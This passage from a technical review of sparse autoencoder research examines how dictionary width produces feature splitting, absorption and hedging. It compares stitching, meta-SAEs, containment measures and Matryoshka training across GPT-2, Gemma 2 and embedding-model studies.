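|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
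| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both dictionaries do worse on the "make sure" inputs, but the narrow one gets worse by twice as much. The pattern is similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents. This comparison can't show that the missing latent causes the narrow dictionary's larger drop, because other latents that only the wide dictionary has may be active on the same inputs. Insertion is better evidence because it changes only which latents take part. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow dictionary lowers its error by almost 10%. The wide dictionary's error is about 18% lower than the narrow one's (2.22 against 2.72), so the added latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

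The researchers repeated insertion and then swapping to move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Inserting novel latents lowers the error and raises L0, because more latents fire on each token. Swapping then brings L0 down. The paper reports that both steps improve reconstruction on average, but its plot of individual swaps shows that most raise the error and nearly all lower L0. Both results can hold if a few swaps, which the plot omits as outliers, lower the error a great deal. Most reconstruction latents contribute a sparser description of information that the narrow dictionary already had.

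Stitching classifies latents by their effect on reconstruction, so a novel latent need not represent a new concept. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent for mathematics, and a wide one has latents for both mathematics and algebra. Peng and colleagues showed with their rearranged sum that training does not fix the cosine between a parent latent and its child. If the algebra direction is perpendicular to the mathematics direction, inserting the algebra latent lowers the error, so it counts as novel. If the two directions are close, it counts as a reconstruction latent. Finding a latent's children therefore requires searching both groups and comparing activations as well as directions.

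In GPT-2, decoder similarity closely tracks activation similarity when latents have similar decoder directions. Leask and colleagues found that it accounts for 87% of the variance in activation similarity among pairs of latents from the 768 and 1,536 dictionaries with a decoder cosine above 0.5. This figure would not cover a perpendicular child of the kind just described.

### Latents with more than one parent

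Some reconstruction latents in the stitching graph resemble several latents from the narrower dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To see whether such latents can be decomposed into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE learns 2,304 meta-latents and represents each original direction as a sum of about four meta-latent directions on average.

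The decomposition of a latent for Albert Einstein includes meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A rugby latent decomposes into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R, among others. The meta-latents resemble latents in ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that many latents in a wide dictionary are combinations of latents in a narrower one.

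Two results limit this conclusion. The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, so its decomposition misses nearly half of the variation among them. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini received the labels of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's own label out of five. It succeeded for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% for guessing, but the wrong options were the labels of random latents from the dictionary, so recognising the general topic was often enough.

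A component of a latent's direction is also not necessarily a parent. "Einstein" implies its components "famous person" and "starts with E". A latent for the Android operating system has components for mobile phones and operating systems, which are plausible parents, but also one for Californian cities, which is not, because Android is not a city. The cities component probably reflects an association in the training text, and a low containment would show that it is not a parent.

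A cosine cut-off is a poor way to find the parents of a child that has several. If a child's direction is an equal mixture of two perpendicular parents, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, which barely passes a cut-off of 0.7. With three such parents, each cosine is about 0.58, and none of them passes. Stitching would then class the child as novel, even though three old latents already represent everything in it. Comparing on/off activations works better. For example, "blue square" has a containment of 1 in both "blue" and "square", because both are active whenever it is.

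Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses the meta-SAE to discourage such mixtures during training. The two SAEs train in alternation, and the main one pays a penalty for every latent $i$ that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild:

$$p_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the direction $d_i$, and $\sigma$ sets how close the reconstruction must be to $d_i$ for the penalty to be large. On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, the penalty lowered the average size of the on/off correlation between pairs of latents by 7.5% compared with an SAE trained without it, but raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. The average label score, which measures how well a language model can use the labels to tell real activating examples from altered ones, rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. Only 51.6% of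 the matched latents scored higher than their counterparts, so the gain is small.

Levinson's examples show latents splitting while the dictionary width stays the same. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised SAE had one for "too hot" and another for "me too". The single latent's label scored 0.727 and the labels of the two narrower latents scored 0.681 and 0.174, so the split did not make the latents easier to label in this case.

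### Tracing latents over several widths

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied arXiv abstracts, about 272,000 in astrophysics and 153,000 in machine learning. An embedding model turned each abstract into one vector, so the latents fire on whole abstracts instead of tokens. For each field, the paper compared TopK SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, and matched every latent in a wider dictionary to the latent in a narrower one with the highest decoder cosine similarity.

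O'Neill and colleagues found latents that recurred across widths with very similar directions, activations and labels. Other latents fired on only some of their nearest neighbour's abstracts and had a narrower or different meaning. O'Neill and colleagues also call these novel, so the term includes latents that split off from a parent. Leask and colleagues would class many of those as reconstruction latents. Matches grew weaker as the dictionaries grew. But k, the number of active latents per abstract, rose with width, from 16 to 32 to 64, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two increases.

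The same study looks for feature families, its term for groups of parent and child latents within a single dictionary. It computes containment for every pair of latents, using abstracts instead of tokens. It discards values below 0.1, keeps the strongest links that join the latents without forming a loop, and points each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. Because a single pass allows a child only one parent, the researchers remove the parents and repeat the procedure, for three passes in total, to find overlapping families.

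If the families are real hierarchies, children should fire with their parent much more often than with one another. In the median family, they did so about 11 times as often in the narrowest astrophysics dictionary, but only 1.2 times as often in the widest machine-learning dictionary. A containment cut-off of 0.1 is also low enough to admit many pairs that are merely associated.

Google DeepMind built the other resource to study width. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at six widths that double from 16,384 to 524,288. They used the same set of sparsity coefficients ($\lambda$ in the loss) at each width, but equal coefficients do not guarantee equal L0, so a comparison needs dictionaries with similar L0 from each width. Training length also differs, with 4 billion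 tokens for the narrowest width and 8 billion for the others. The collection includes dictionaries with about a million latents for the same layers, but Lieberum and colleagues leave them out of the width study because their coefficients came from a different range.

Most latents fire less often as the dictionary widens. Lieberum and colleagues measured this over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that a small group of extremely frequent latents remained. Feature splitting would produce this drop in frequency, but so would new latents for rare concepts. The paper lists feature splitting and how much narrow SAEs miss among the open problems that its collection of SAEs is meant to help study.

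### Later work on the Gemma Scope widths

Researchers have since mostly compared these dictionaries as wholes, without following individual latents from one width to the next. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, covers Gemma Scope widths from 16,000 to a million latents. Scores get worse at larger widths for absorption and for two tests of how cleanly latents isolate a concept. In one of these, targeted probe perturbation, researchers remove the latents most closely tied to one category and check whether a simple classifier for that category fails while classifiers for other categories still work. Leask and colleagues saw a similar decline on GPT-2, though not with every increase in width. When they tested how well the single best latent identified a category, such as the sentiment of a review, the best width depended on the dataset.

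A narrow dictionary can also lack what a task needs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeated its experiments on text collections with the 16k and 65k dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The 65k dictionary recovered some of the correlations that the researchers had planted in the texts, with a lot of noise, and the 16k dictionary recovered none. None of the 16k dictionary's labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic", which probably explains the failure, though a latent with a vaguer label might still respond to Croatian text.

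Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, ask how many of the added latents affect the model's output. They compared seven dictionaries with similar L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. The number of latents that fire on more than one token in 10,000 rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. They estimated each latent's effect with attribution patching, which uses gradients to predict how far the output would move if the latent's activation changed. They set a threshold that the top 2% of latents in the narrowest dictionary (328 latents) passed. In the widest dictionary, 1,427 latents passed the same threshold, 4.35 times as many.

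Splitting can lower this count even when the latents' combined influence stays the same. If the threshold is 2 and a latent with a score of 4 splits into three children that score about 1.3 each, the number of latents above the threshold drops from one to none. Sarkar and Deka suggest this explanation for a dip in their curve at 65,536 latents. It could also account for part of the gap between 15.6 and 4.35. They tested this explanation only through the similarity of the latents' scores, because they had not kept the decoder weights from their runs. The scores are also approximations. They correlate at 0.84 with exact patching, but only at 0.36 with the effect of setting a latent to zero. Matching the latents around the dip by direction and containment, which the public weights allow, would be a more direct test.

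*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the layer-12 dictionaries, with widths up to 524,288, as a baseline for a new type of SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* explains that the newer Gemma Scope 2 trains several nested widths within one dictionary. Its narrow and wide latents are therefore not independent samples, unlike the dictionaries of different widths in the 2024 series.

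### How far splitting can go

Some of the splits that appear when a dictionary is made wider do not seem to follow finer structure in the model, so a wider dictionary may not be worth interpreting. Shi and colleagues describe an example from GPT-2 Small, on a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. One relevant property concerns position in the sentence and has only two values, but an SAE spread it over at least ten latents, each active on its own small set of prompts with no recognisable theme. Narrow dictionaries can cause the opposite problem, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. When there are fewer latents than features, one latent may merge features that tend to occur together. A split in a wider dictionary may then separate merged features instead of refining a concept.

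*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best possible dictionary must satisfy and uses them to explain hierarchical splitting, and even endless splitting, as results of the training objective. Trained SAEs met these conditions on their training data but failed them more often as the test text became less similar to that data. A parent and child latent identified on one collection of text may therefore not keep the same relation on another.

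Whether latents keep splitting as the dictionary widens depends partly on how strongly training rewards sparsity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks, with 64 hidden neurons, on three puzzles of four bits each, so that the number of meaningful features had a known limit. It then widened the SAE from 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off. With 0.01 it kept growing at every width, and with 10 the SAE lost its features altogether. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for a language model, but a researcher can check whether a split also appears in dictionaries with the same width and a different L0.

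Widening a dictionary can also divide a feature that varies along a continuum among more latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model features that occupy several dimensions, which they call manifolds. An SAE can use many latents to cover different parts of one manifold, and each added latent makes the cover a little finer. In one regime of their model, so many latents are used this way that the SAE represents far fewer features than it has latents. The resulting latents would be neighbours on a continuum, with no condition separating one from the next, so a label for each would have to describe a range. Michaud and colleagues offer only a preliminary discussion of whether SAEs trained on language models are in this regime.

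## Why do parent latents vanish in wider dictionaries, and do they return?

A narrow dictionary may have one latent for a broad concept, while a wider one has latents for many special cases of that concept and none that fires on all of it. Chanin and colleagues attribute this to sparsity pressure during training and doubt that changing the width or sparsity would solve it. Peng and colleagues expect the parent to return once the dictionary is wide enough and enough latents can be active at once. The two groups studied different kinds of models and made different assumptions about how strongly parents and children activate, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

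### Why sparsity rewards absorption

A dictionary might have one latent for female names and another for the name "Lily". If the general latent fires on every female name, each "Lily" activates both. The same reconstruction needs only one latent if the "Lily" latent's decoder direction becomes the sum of both directions and the general latent stays off. If the same happens with "Sue", the general latent fires on Anna, Maria and Grace but not on Lily or Sue. A labelling model given only the latent's strongest activations would still label it "female names", because those activations cannot include the skipped names.

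Absorption reduces the L1 penalty in SAEs that use one, because the penalty sums each latent's activation times the length of its decoder direction. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both active with strength 1. Two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the loss, in units of the penalty weight, while a single latent whose direction is the sum adds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it allows only a fixed number of latents per input, so when absorption removes the need for one latent, another can be active on the same token.

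Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small simulation. They created four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on sums of them. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features a child of the most common one, so that it fired only when its parent did. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent now pointed in a combination of both features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct. A lack of width cannot explain this, since the SAE had a latent for every feature.

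Absorption costs nothing in this simulation because every feature fires with strength 1. In the rearranged sum that showed why training does not fix the cosine between parent and child, put −1 for $\lambda$:

$$z_p a_p+z_c a_c=(z_p-z_c)\,a_p+z_c\,(a_c+a_p)$$

If parent and child are always equally active, the parent's term disappears and the child's latent alone represents both features. If the child is weaker than the parent, the parent's latent still has to fire, but less strongly. If the child is stronger, the parent's latent would need a negative activation, which an SAE does not allow. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be more active than its parent, so they consider only $\lambda \geq 0$.

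### "Starts with S" and "short"

To look for absorption in real models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used prompts that ask for the first letter of a word after some solved examples. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the residual stream at the word's token and picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. They scored the probes and latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. No Gemma Scope SAE did as well as the probes.

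The latent for S in one of the layer-3 dictionaries reached an F1 of 0.81. The "short" latent fires where the S latent fails to. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's cosine, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

Two interventions showed that the model uses this component. Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent's activation to zero and measured the model's preference for the correct letter, defined as the correct letter's score minus the average score of the other 25. The preference fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. They then repeated the test after deleting the part of the latent's direction that points along the probe, and the effect disappeared. Without these interventions, the link between "short" and S would be hard to find,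 because the two latents don't fire together and a cosine of 0.12 is far below any cut-off researchers use for matching.

The same tests, automated, give an absorption rate for each letter:

1. Find the latent, or the few latents after a split, that together identify the letter best. A latent joins the group if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
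3. On each such token, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's answer. Count an absorption if the top latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the probe gets right.

The absorption rate was higher in dictionaries of 65k latents than in those of 16k, and higher when fewer latents were active. Both trends follow from the mechanism. A latent can absorb a word's first letter only if it is specific to that word, and wider dictionaries have latents for more words. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. They used an L1 penalty for both models and also TopK for Llama.

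They consider the rate an underestimate. It counts only cases in which a single latent clearly dominates and the main latents are completely silent, so it leaves out parents that fire weakly and groups of latents that absorb a letter together. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the word's own token has little effect. The evidence comes from spelling, which is an unusual hierarchy because a word's first letter never depends on context.

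### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption gets worse with width, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrow dictionaries have a different problem. This is the hedging that Shi and colleagues mention, in which one latent mixes correlated features that the dictionary is too narrow to separate.

The smallest case is an SAE with one latent and a parent feature that is present on 25% of inputs. On a fifth of those inputs, or 5% of the total, a child is present too. The ideal latent would have exactly the parent's direction, $f_1$. Tilting it towards the child's direction, $f_2$, by an angle $\theta$ makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the parent is alone and better when the child is there. The average squared length that the latent reconstructs is

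$$0.20\cos^2\theta+0.05\,(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2$$

which is largest at an angle of about 13 degrees. At that angle, the child's share of the direction is 0.24 times the parent's. In the trained SAE, the latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent, so this simple calculation, which ignores the L1 penalty and the bias, accounts well for the result. A stronger penalty doesn't remove the tilt, because the child never fires without the parent and the mixed latent is therefore active no more often than a pure one.

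| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reward for using fewer latents | Reward for reconstructing several features with one latent |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |
| Requires | A parent and a child | Any correlation, including a negative one |
| Effect on the parent's latent | The encoder changes and the decoder does not | Both change in the same way |

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both the enlarged and the original version on the same 250 million tokens. If the old latents had contained parts of the new ones, their decoder directions should have lost those parts in the enlarged version. They measured how much the old directions differed between the two versions along the new latents, and subtracted what random directions would give. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B,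 the effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank with width but had not reached zero at 65,536 latents, the widest dictionary they tested.

In one case, a single latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192 and came to respond to style sheets in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly, but not only, for linking style sheets. A parent latent can therefore change direction when its child gets a latent. The cosine between the parent's versions in a narrow and a wide dictionary will then fall below 1, even if the concept stays the same.

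### A price at which one direction replaces a family

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when representing several related concepts by their shared direction becomes more efficient. They call this absorption because the parent direction replaces its children, which is the reverse of absorption in the first-letter experiments, where the children take over from the parent.

In their model each child's direction is $v+\alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the direction that the whole family shares, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ is the size of the specific part. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. Suppose $k$ children are active on one input and every active latent costs $\lambda$. With one latent per child, the reconstruction is perfect and costs $k\lambda$. A single latent for $v$ costs $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2k$. The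 shared latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

If the input mentions apples, bananas and pears and $\alpha^2$ is 0.25, the threshold is 0.375. If it mentions only one of them, no sparsity penalty makes the loss lower with the shared latent. The formula therefore does not apply to "short", because a token cannot be two words at once.

The threshold correctly predicted the result in all 30 settings of a direct cost calculation, which nearly restates the theorem, and in 12 of 16 settings with trained TopK SAEs. The test on a language model is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested public SAEs for Pythia-160M on noun families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their preregistered test failed, with a correlation of +0.41 where they had required −0.6 or lower. They attributed the failure to family size and designed a new measure that compares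 how well the decoder represents the parent and the children. They fixed this measure before testing it on new families, where the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, but they defined the family direction differently for each layer.

They also conclude that hedging does not explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents nearly coincide, with a median cosine of 0.94. But hedging changes both directions alike, so a high cosine does not rule it out. Adding a parent direction to the residual stream had the same median effect on the model's preference for the parent word as adding a child direction, so the interventions don't separate parents from children either.

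### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues make a prediction about what happens as a dictionary keeps growing. They assume that a model builds each activation vector from a fixed stock of $M$ features, which they call atoms, with at most $K$ of them active on one input. A dictionary with $m$ latents, fewer than $M$, cannot hold them all. According to their recovery principle, training still finds the common atoms. It recovers atom $i$ if

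$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m),\qquad T(m)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_{(j)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, $p_{(j)}$ is that share for the $j$-th most common atom, and $T(m)$ adds up the shares of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. The constant $C$ depends on how exact the recovery must be but not on the dictionary's width. Widening the dictionary shrinks $T(m)$, so the list of recovered atoms grows, and atoms that a narrow dictionary recovered stay on it.

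Blending two things into one latent helps a narrow dictionary only if the two almost never occur apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day and coins one word for both. To describe a tree elsewhere, this person would need another word for "without the sidewalk", and would then use as many words as with "tree" and "sidewalk". The theorem therefore requires that each atom sometimes occurs without any given other one. It also requires that the SAE allows exactly $K$ active latents, that its loss comes within a constant factor of the best possible, and that the atoms' strengths vary freely.

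A child never occurs without its parent, so hierarchies violate the first of these conditions. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families with one parent and two children. If the family is common enough, the SAE recovers the activations of all three, but not necessarily their directions.

The theorem guarantees little in practice. Suppose the $j$-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/j^2$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the theorem guarantees recovery of the $\sqrt{m/C}$ most common atoms. If $C$ were 4, that would be 32 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 181 for one of 131,072. In simulations with known atoms, Peng and colleagues found that trained SAEs recover a much larger share, so the case for the theory rests mainly on experiments.

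### How many latents survive widening

The TopK SAEs had widths doubling from 512 to 131,072 and were trained on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The number of active latents rose with width, from 32 to 128. A latent counts as persistent here if it has a match by decoder direction, at the 0.7 cut-off, in every wider dictionary. For width 4,096, there are five wider dictionaries.

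| Width (original k) | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Same with k = 128, Gemini | Same with k = 128, Nemotron | Matched in another seed of equal width, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 (32) | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 (64) | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The last column gives the baseline for comparing widths. At width 4,096, changing only the seed leaves 13% of Gemini latents without a match. Also requiring matches in five wider dictionaries leaves about another 14% unmatched. At 32,768, requiring matches in wider dictionaries adds only six points, so most of the latents that fail to persist there would also be missing from a second dictionary of the same width.

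Persistent latents tend to be more frequent than non-persistent ones, as the theory predicts. If we pick one of each at random from a dictionary with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the persistent one is more frequent in 80% to 92% of cases, depending on the model and width.

Persistence also depends on how sparse the narrow dictionary is. When Peng and colleagues retrained the narrow dictionaries to be less sparse, with 128 active latents, the share of persistent latents fell in five of six cases, by up to 16 points. They compared the retrained dictionaries with the original wider ones, many of which allow fewer than 128, so the result may differ if every width used the same number of active latents.

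Matching by direction cannot detect absorption. An absorbed parent stops firing on some of its tokens but keeps its decoder direction, so it still counts as persistent. Activation correlation is sensitive to the missing activations, and persistence at width 4,096 was lower by that measure. In the simulations, setting k far too small reduced activation persistence more than direction persistence.

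### Mid-size splitting

To find out whether parents return, Peng and colleagues tested three hierarchies with known membership: the 200,000 most frequent English words, grouped by first letter and by first two letters; about 69,000 cities, grouped by country and continent; and about 123,000 species, grouped by taxonomic rank from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold that best identified it on half of the data, then measured F1 on the other half. Averaged over categories, F1 was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of all three hierarchies.

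Some parent latents get worse and then improve as the dictionary widens, such as the best latent for words starting with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries, whose F1 falls and then rises again. The table shows how many words in each of three two-letter groups the relevant latents fire on.

| Width (k) | Latent | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | Starts with "a" | 96% | 88% | 99% |
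| 2,048 (32) | Starts with "a" | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 (32) | One latent per group | 87% | 89% | 78% |
| 131,072 (128) | Starts with "a" | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 (128) | One latent per group | 75% | 80% | 77% |

At width 2,048 the general latent still exists, but it misses most of the words that belong to the narrower latents, much like the S latent that misses "short". Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting because it affects medium-sized dictionaries. The splitting also appears for other letters.

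Width and sparsity both change in the table, and sparsity seems to matter more. When Peng and colleagues also gave the narrower dictionaries 128 active latents, the U-shape disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This agrees with the first-letter results in Gemma 2 2B, where absorption was rarer at higher L0. The return of the "a" latent is therefore weak evidence for the effect of width, since the parent never went missing when k was large enough.

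### The pet example

Peng and colleagues explain the U-shape with a family of three atoms for pet, dog and cat. Assume that their directions $p$, $d$ and $c$ are perpendicular with length 1, that every active atom has strength 1, and that dogs and cats are equally common. Every input about a pet is then either $p+d$ or $p+c$. The best dictionary depends on how many latents are available for the family.

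- With one latent, the best direction is $(2p+d+c)/\sqrt{6}$. It fires on all pets and reconstructs each of them as $p+d/2+c/2$, which leaves a squared error of 0.5.
- With two latents, the best directions are $(p+d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. One fires on dogs and the other on cats, the error is zero, and no latent fires on all pets.
- With three latents, the directions can be $p$, $d$ and $c$ themselves. A dog then activates two latents, and one latent again fires on all pets.

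Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules. The one-latent molecule is a case of hedging, and the mid-size pair resembles absorption carried to the point where the parent has lost all its tokens. Their cosines with the other directions are:

| | Mid-size dog latent | Mid-size cat latent | Pure pet | Pure dog | Pure cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
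| Mid-size dog latent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

With a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7, the narrow dictionary's single latent matches both children in the mid-size dictionary. In the wide dictionary it matches only the parent, and both children are far below the cut-off. Stitching would therefore class the pure dog latent as novel, although the narrow dictionary already had a latent that fires on every dog. Comparing cosines within the wide dictionary is even less useful, because the pure parent is perpendicular to its children. Cosine similarity stops identifying the children once a dictionary is large enough to separate their directions from their parent's.

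Containment does not have this problem. The pure dog latent has a containment of 1 in both the narrow dictionary's single latent and the wide dictionary's pet latent. Activation correlation is borderline because each child fires only half as often as the parent, and a child must fire at least about that often to reach a correlation of 0.7.

The Gemini dictionaries behave similarly. At width 2,048, the decoder direction of the "ab" latent is about 0.85 times the widest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. The median cosine between the latents for "a" and for the two-letter groups that begin with it falls from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. Peng and colleagues take the closeness of Anthropic's San Francisco latents as a sign that these latents are molecules and that those SAEs allow too few active latents. If they are right, a dictionary that separated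 the San Francisco latents properly would lose the closeness that makes them easy to find by cosine.

The pet example does not prove that the parent returns. When every strength is 1, the two mid-size latents already reconstruct every pet perfectly with one active latent, so a third latent brings no improvement, and an L1 penalty would be lower for this mixed pair than for the pure directions (1.41 against 2). The pure directions are better only if the strengths vary independently, so that some texts are strongly about pets and only slightly about dogs, and others the reverse. No single direction can then reconstruct all dogs, and a second active latent improves the reconstruction enough to justify using it. The theorem assumes such variation, but the strengths did not vary at all in the simulation by Chanin and colleagues, where absorption appeared even with one latent per feature.

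### Extracting parent–child pairs by containment

Because directions are unreliable for this purpose, Peng and colleagues searched for parents and children inside the widest Gemini dictionary through activations alone. They counted a latent as active on a text if its activation exceeded 0.05, and used all 89.8 million texts. A pair qualified as parent and child if it met these conditions:

- The child is active on at least 100 texts, parent and child are active together on at least 100, and the parent is active on more texts than the child.
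- The containment of the child in the parent is at least 0.70, after a correction for small samples.
- The parent has the child on at most half of its own texts.
- The lift is at least 5.

The correction replaces the observed containment $\hat p$ by the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, where $n$ is the number of texts on which the child is active and $z=1.96$:

$$L=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

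The correction lowers a containment of 90% to 82.6% if it comes from 100 texts and to 88.0% if it comes from 1,000. In the earlier worked example, the parent fires on 190 of the child's 200 tokens, so the pair would have a corrected containment of 0.91. It would meet every condition, although its correlation of 0.42 is well below 0.7.

The search found 154,316 pairs. When latent A was a parent of B and B was a parent of C, Peng and colleagues then deleted any direct link from A to C. This left 114,762 pairs, a little under one per latent, including lineages such as music, jazz and John Coltrane, or food, potatoes and hash browns. A child can keep several parents, which is useful when a latent narrows two concepts at once.

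These conditions are stricter than O'Neill and colleagues' containment cut-off of 0.1, but they still measure co-occurrence. Peng and colleagues read example texts for the 66 latents they display and chose branches that made sense, so nobody knows what share of the 114,762 pairs are broader and narrower versions of the same concept. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues classed nearly all of their containment links as merely predictive. The search also misses any child that has absorbed its parent, because the two no longer fire together.

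### Are there canonical units?

Leask and colleagues concluded from stitching and meta-SAEs that SAEs do not find canonical units, because narrow dictionaries are incomplete and many wide latents are combinations of narrow ones. The atomic theory predicts the reverse, that narrow latents are mixtures of wide ones. In an example from Peng and colleagues, one latent in the Gemini dictionary of width 4,096 responds to "transform", the Transformers toy franchise and electrical transformers. Its direction is close to a combination of 17 latents from the widest dictionary (cosine 0.975), including separate latents for each meaning.

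Both kinds of mixture can exist, so the examples alone don't settle the matter. Peng and colleagues also prove that if a model builds its activations from atoms, any other dictionary of the same size and sparsity that reconstructs them perfectly must contain the same atoms, and a smaller one must activate at least twice as many latents on some inputs. This theorem doesn't contradict Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, in which the wider dictionary needs one latent per input and the narrower one needs two, because the example works only if every blue square is equally blue and equally square. If the two strengths vary separately, a single "blue square" direction cannot reproduce them, and the theorem applies.

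Whether SAEs find canonical units may thus depend, as absorption does, on how independently the strengths of related concepts vary inside a model. Peng and colleagues assume that these strengths vary freely. They also treat the widest dictionary's latents as the atoms in their decompositions, but the study has no wider dictionary to test whether those latents would split again.

Peng and colleagues' results come from embedding models, and they name residual streams as the next thing to test, whereas Leask and colleagues studied the residual streams of GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The evidence from residual streams so far points the other way. In *SAEBench*, absorption got worse as the Gemma Scope dictionaries widened. Defenders of the theory could reply that those dictionaries allow too few active latents, as Peng and colleagues argue about Anthropic's. But nobody knows the right number for a language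 model, and unless researchers choose it before they look for the missing parents, defenders could give the same reply after any failure.

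## Can a dictionary be trained so that its parents and children are known?

Researchers can change the training objective so that broad latents survive in a wide dictionary. Some designs also record which broad latent each narrow latent belongs to, so nobody has to match them after training.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is one dictionary whose first latents must also work as a smaller dictionary on their own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing widths, the last of which is the full width, and add up the reconstruction errors at all of them:

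$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|x-\Big(b_{dec}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i\,d_i\Big)\Big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The last term is a standard addition that keeps latents from dying. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the widths were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents are used in all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 are used only in the fifth.

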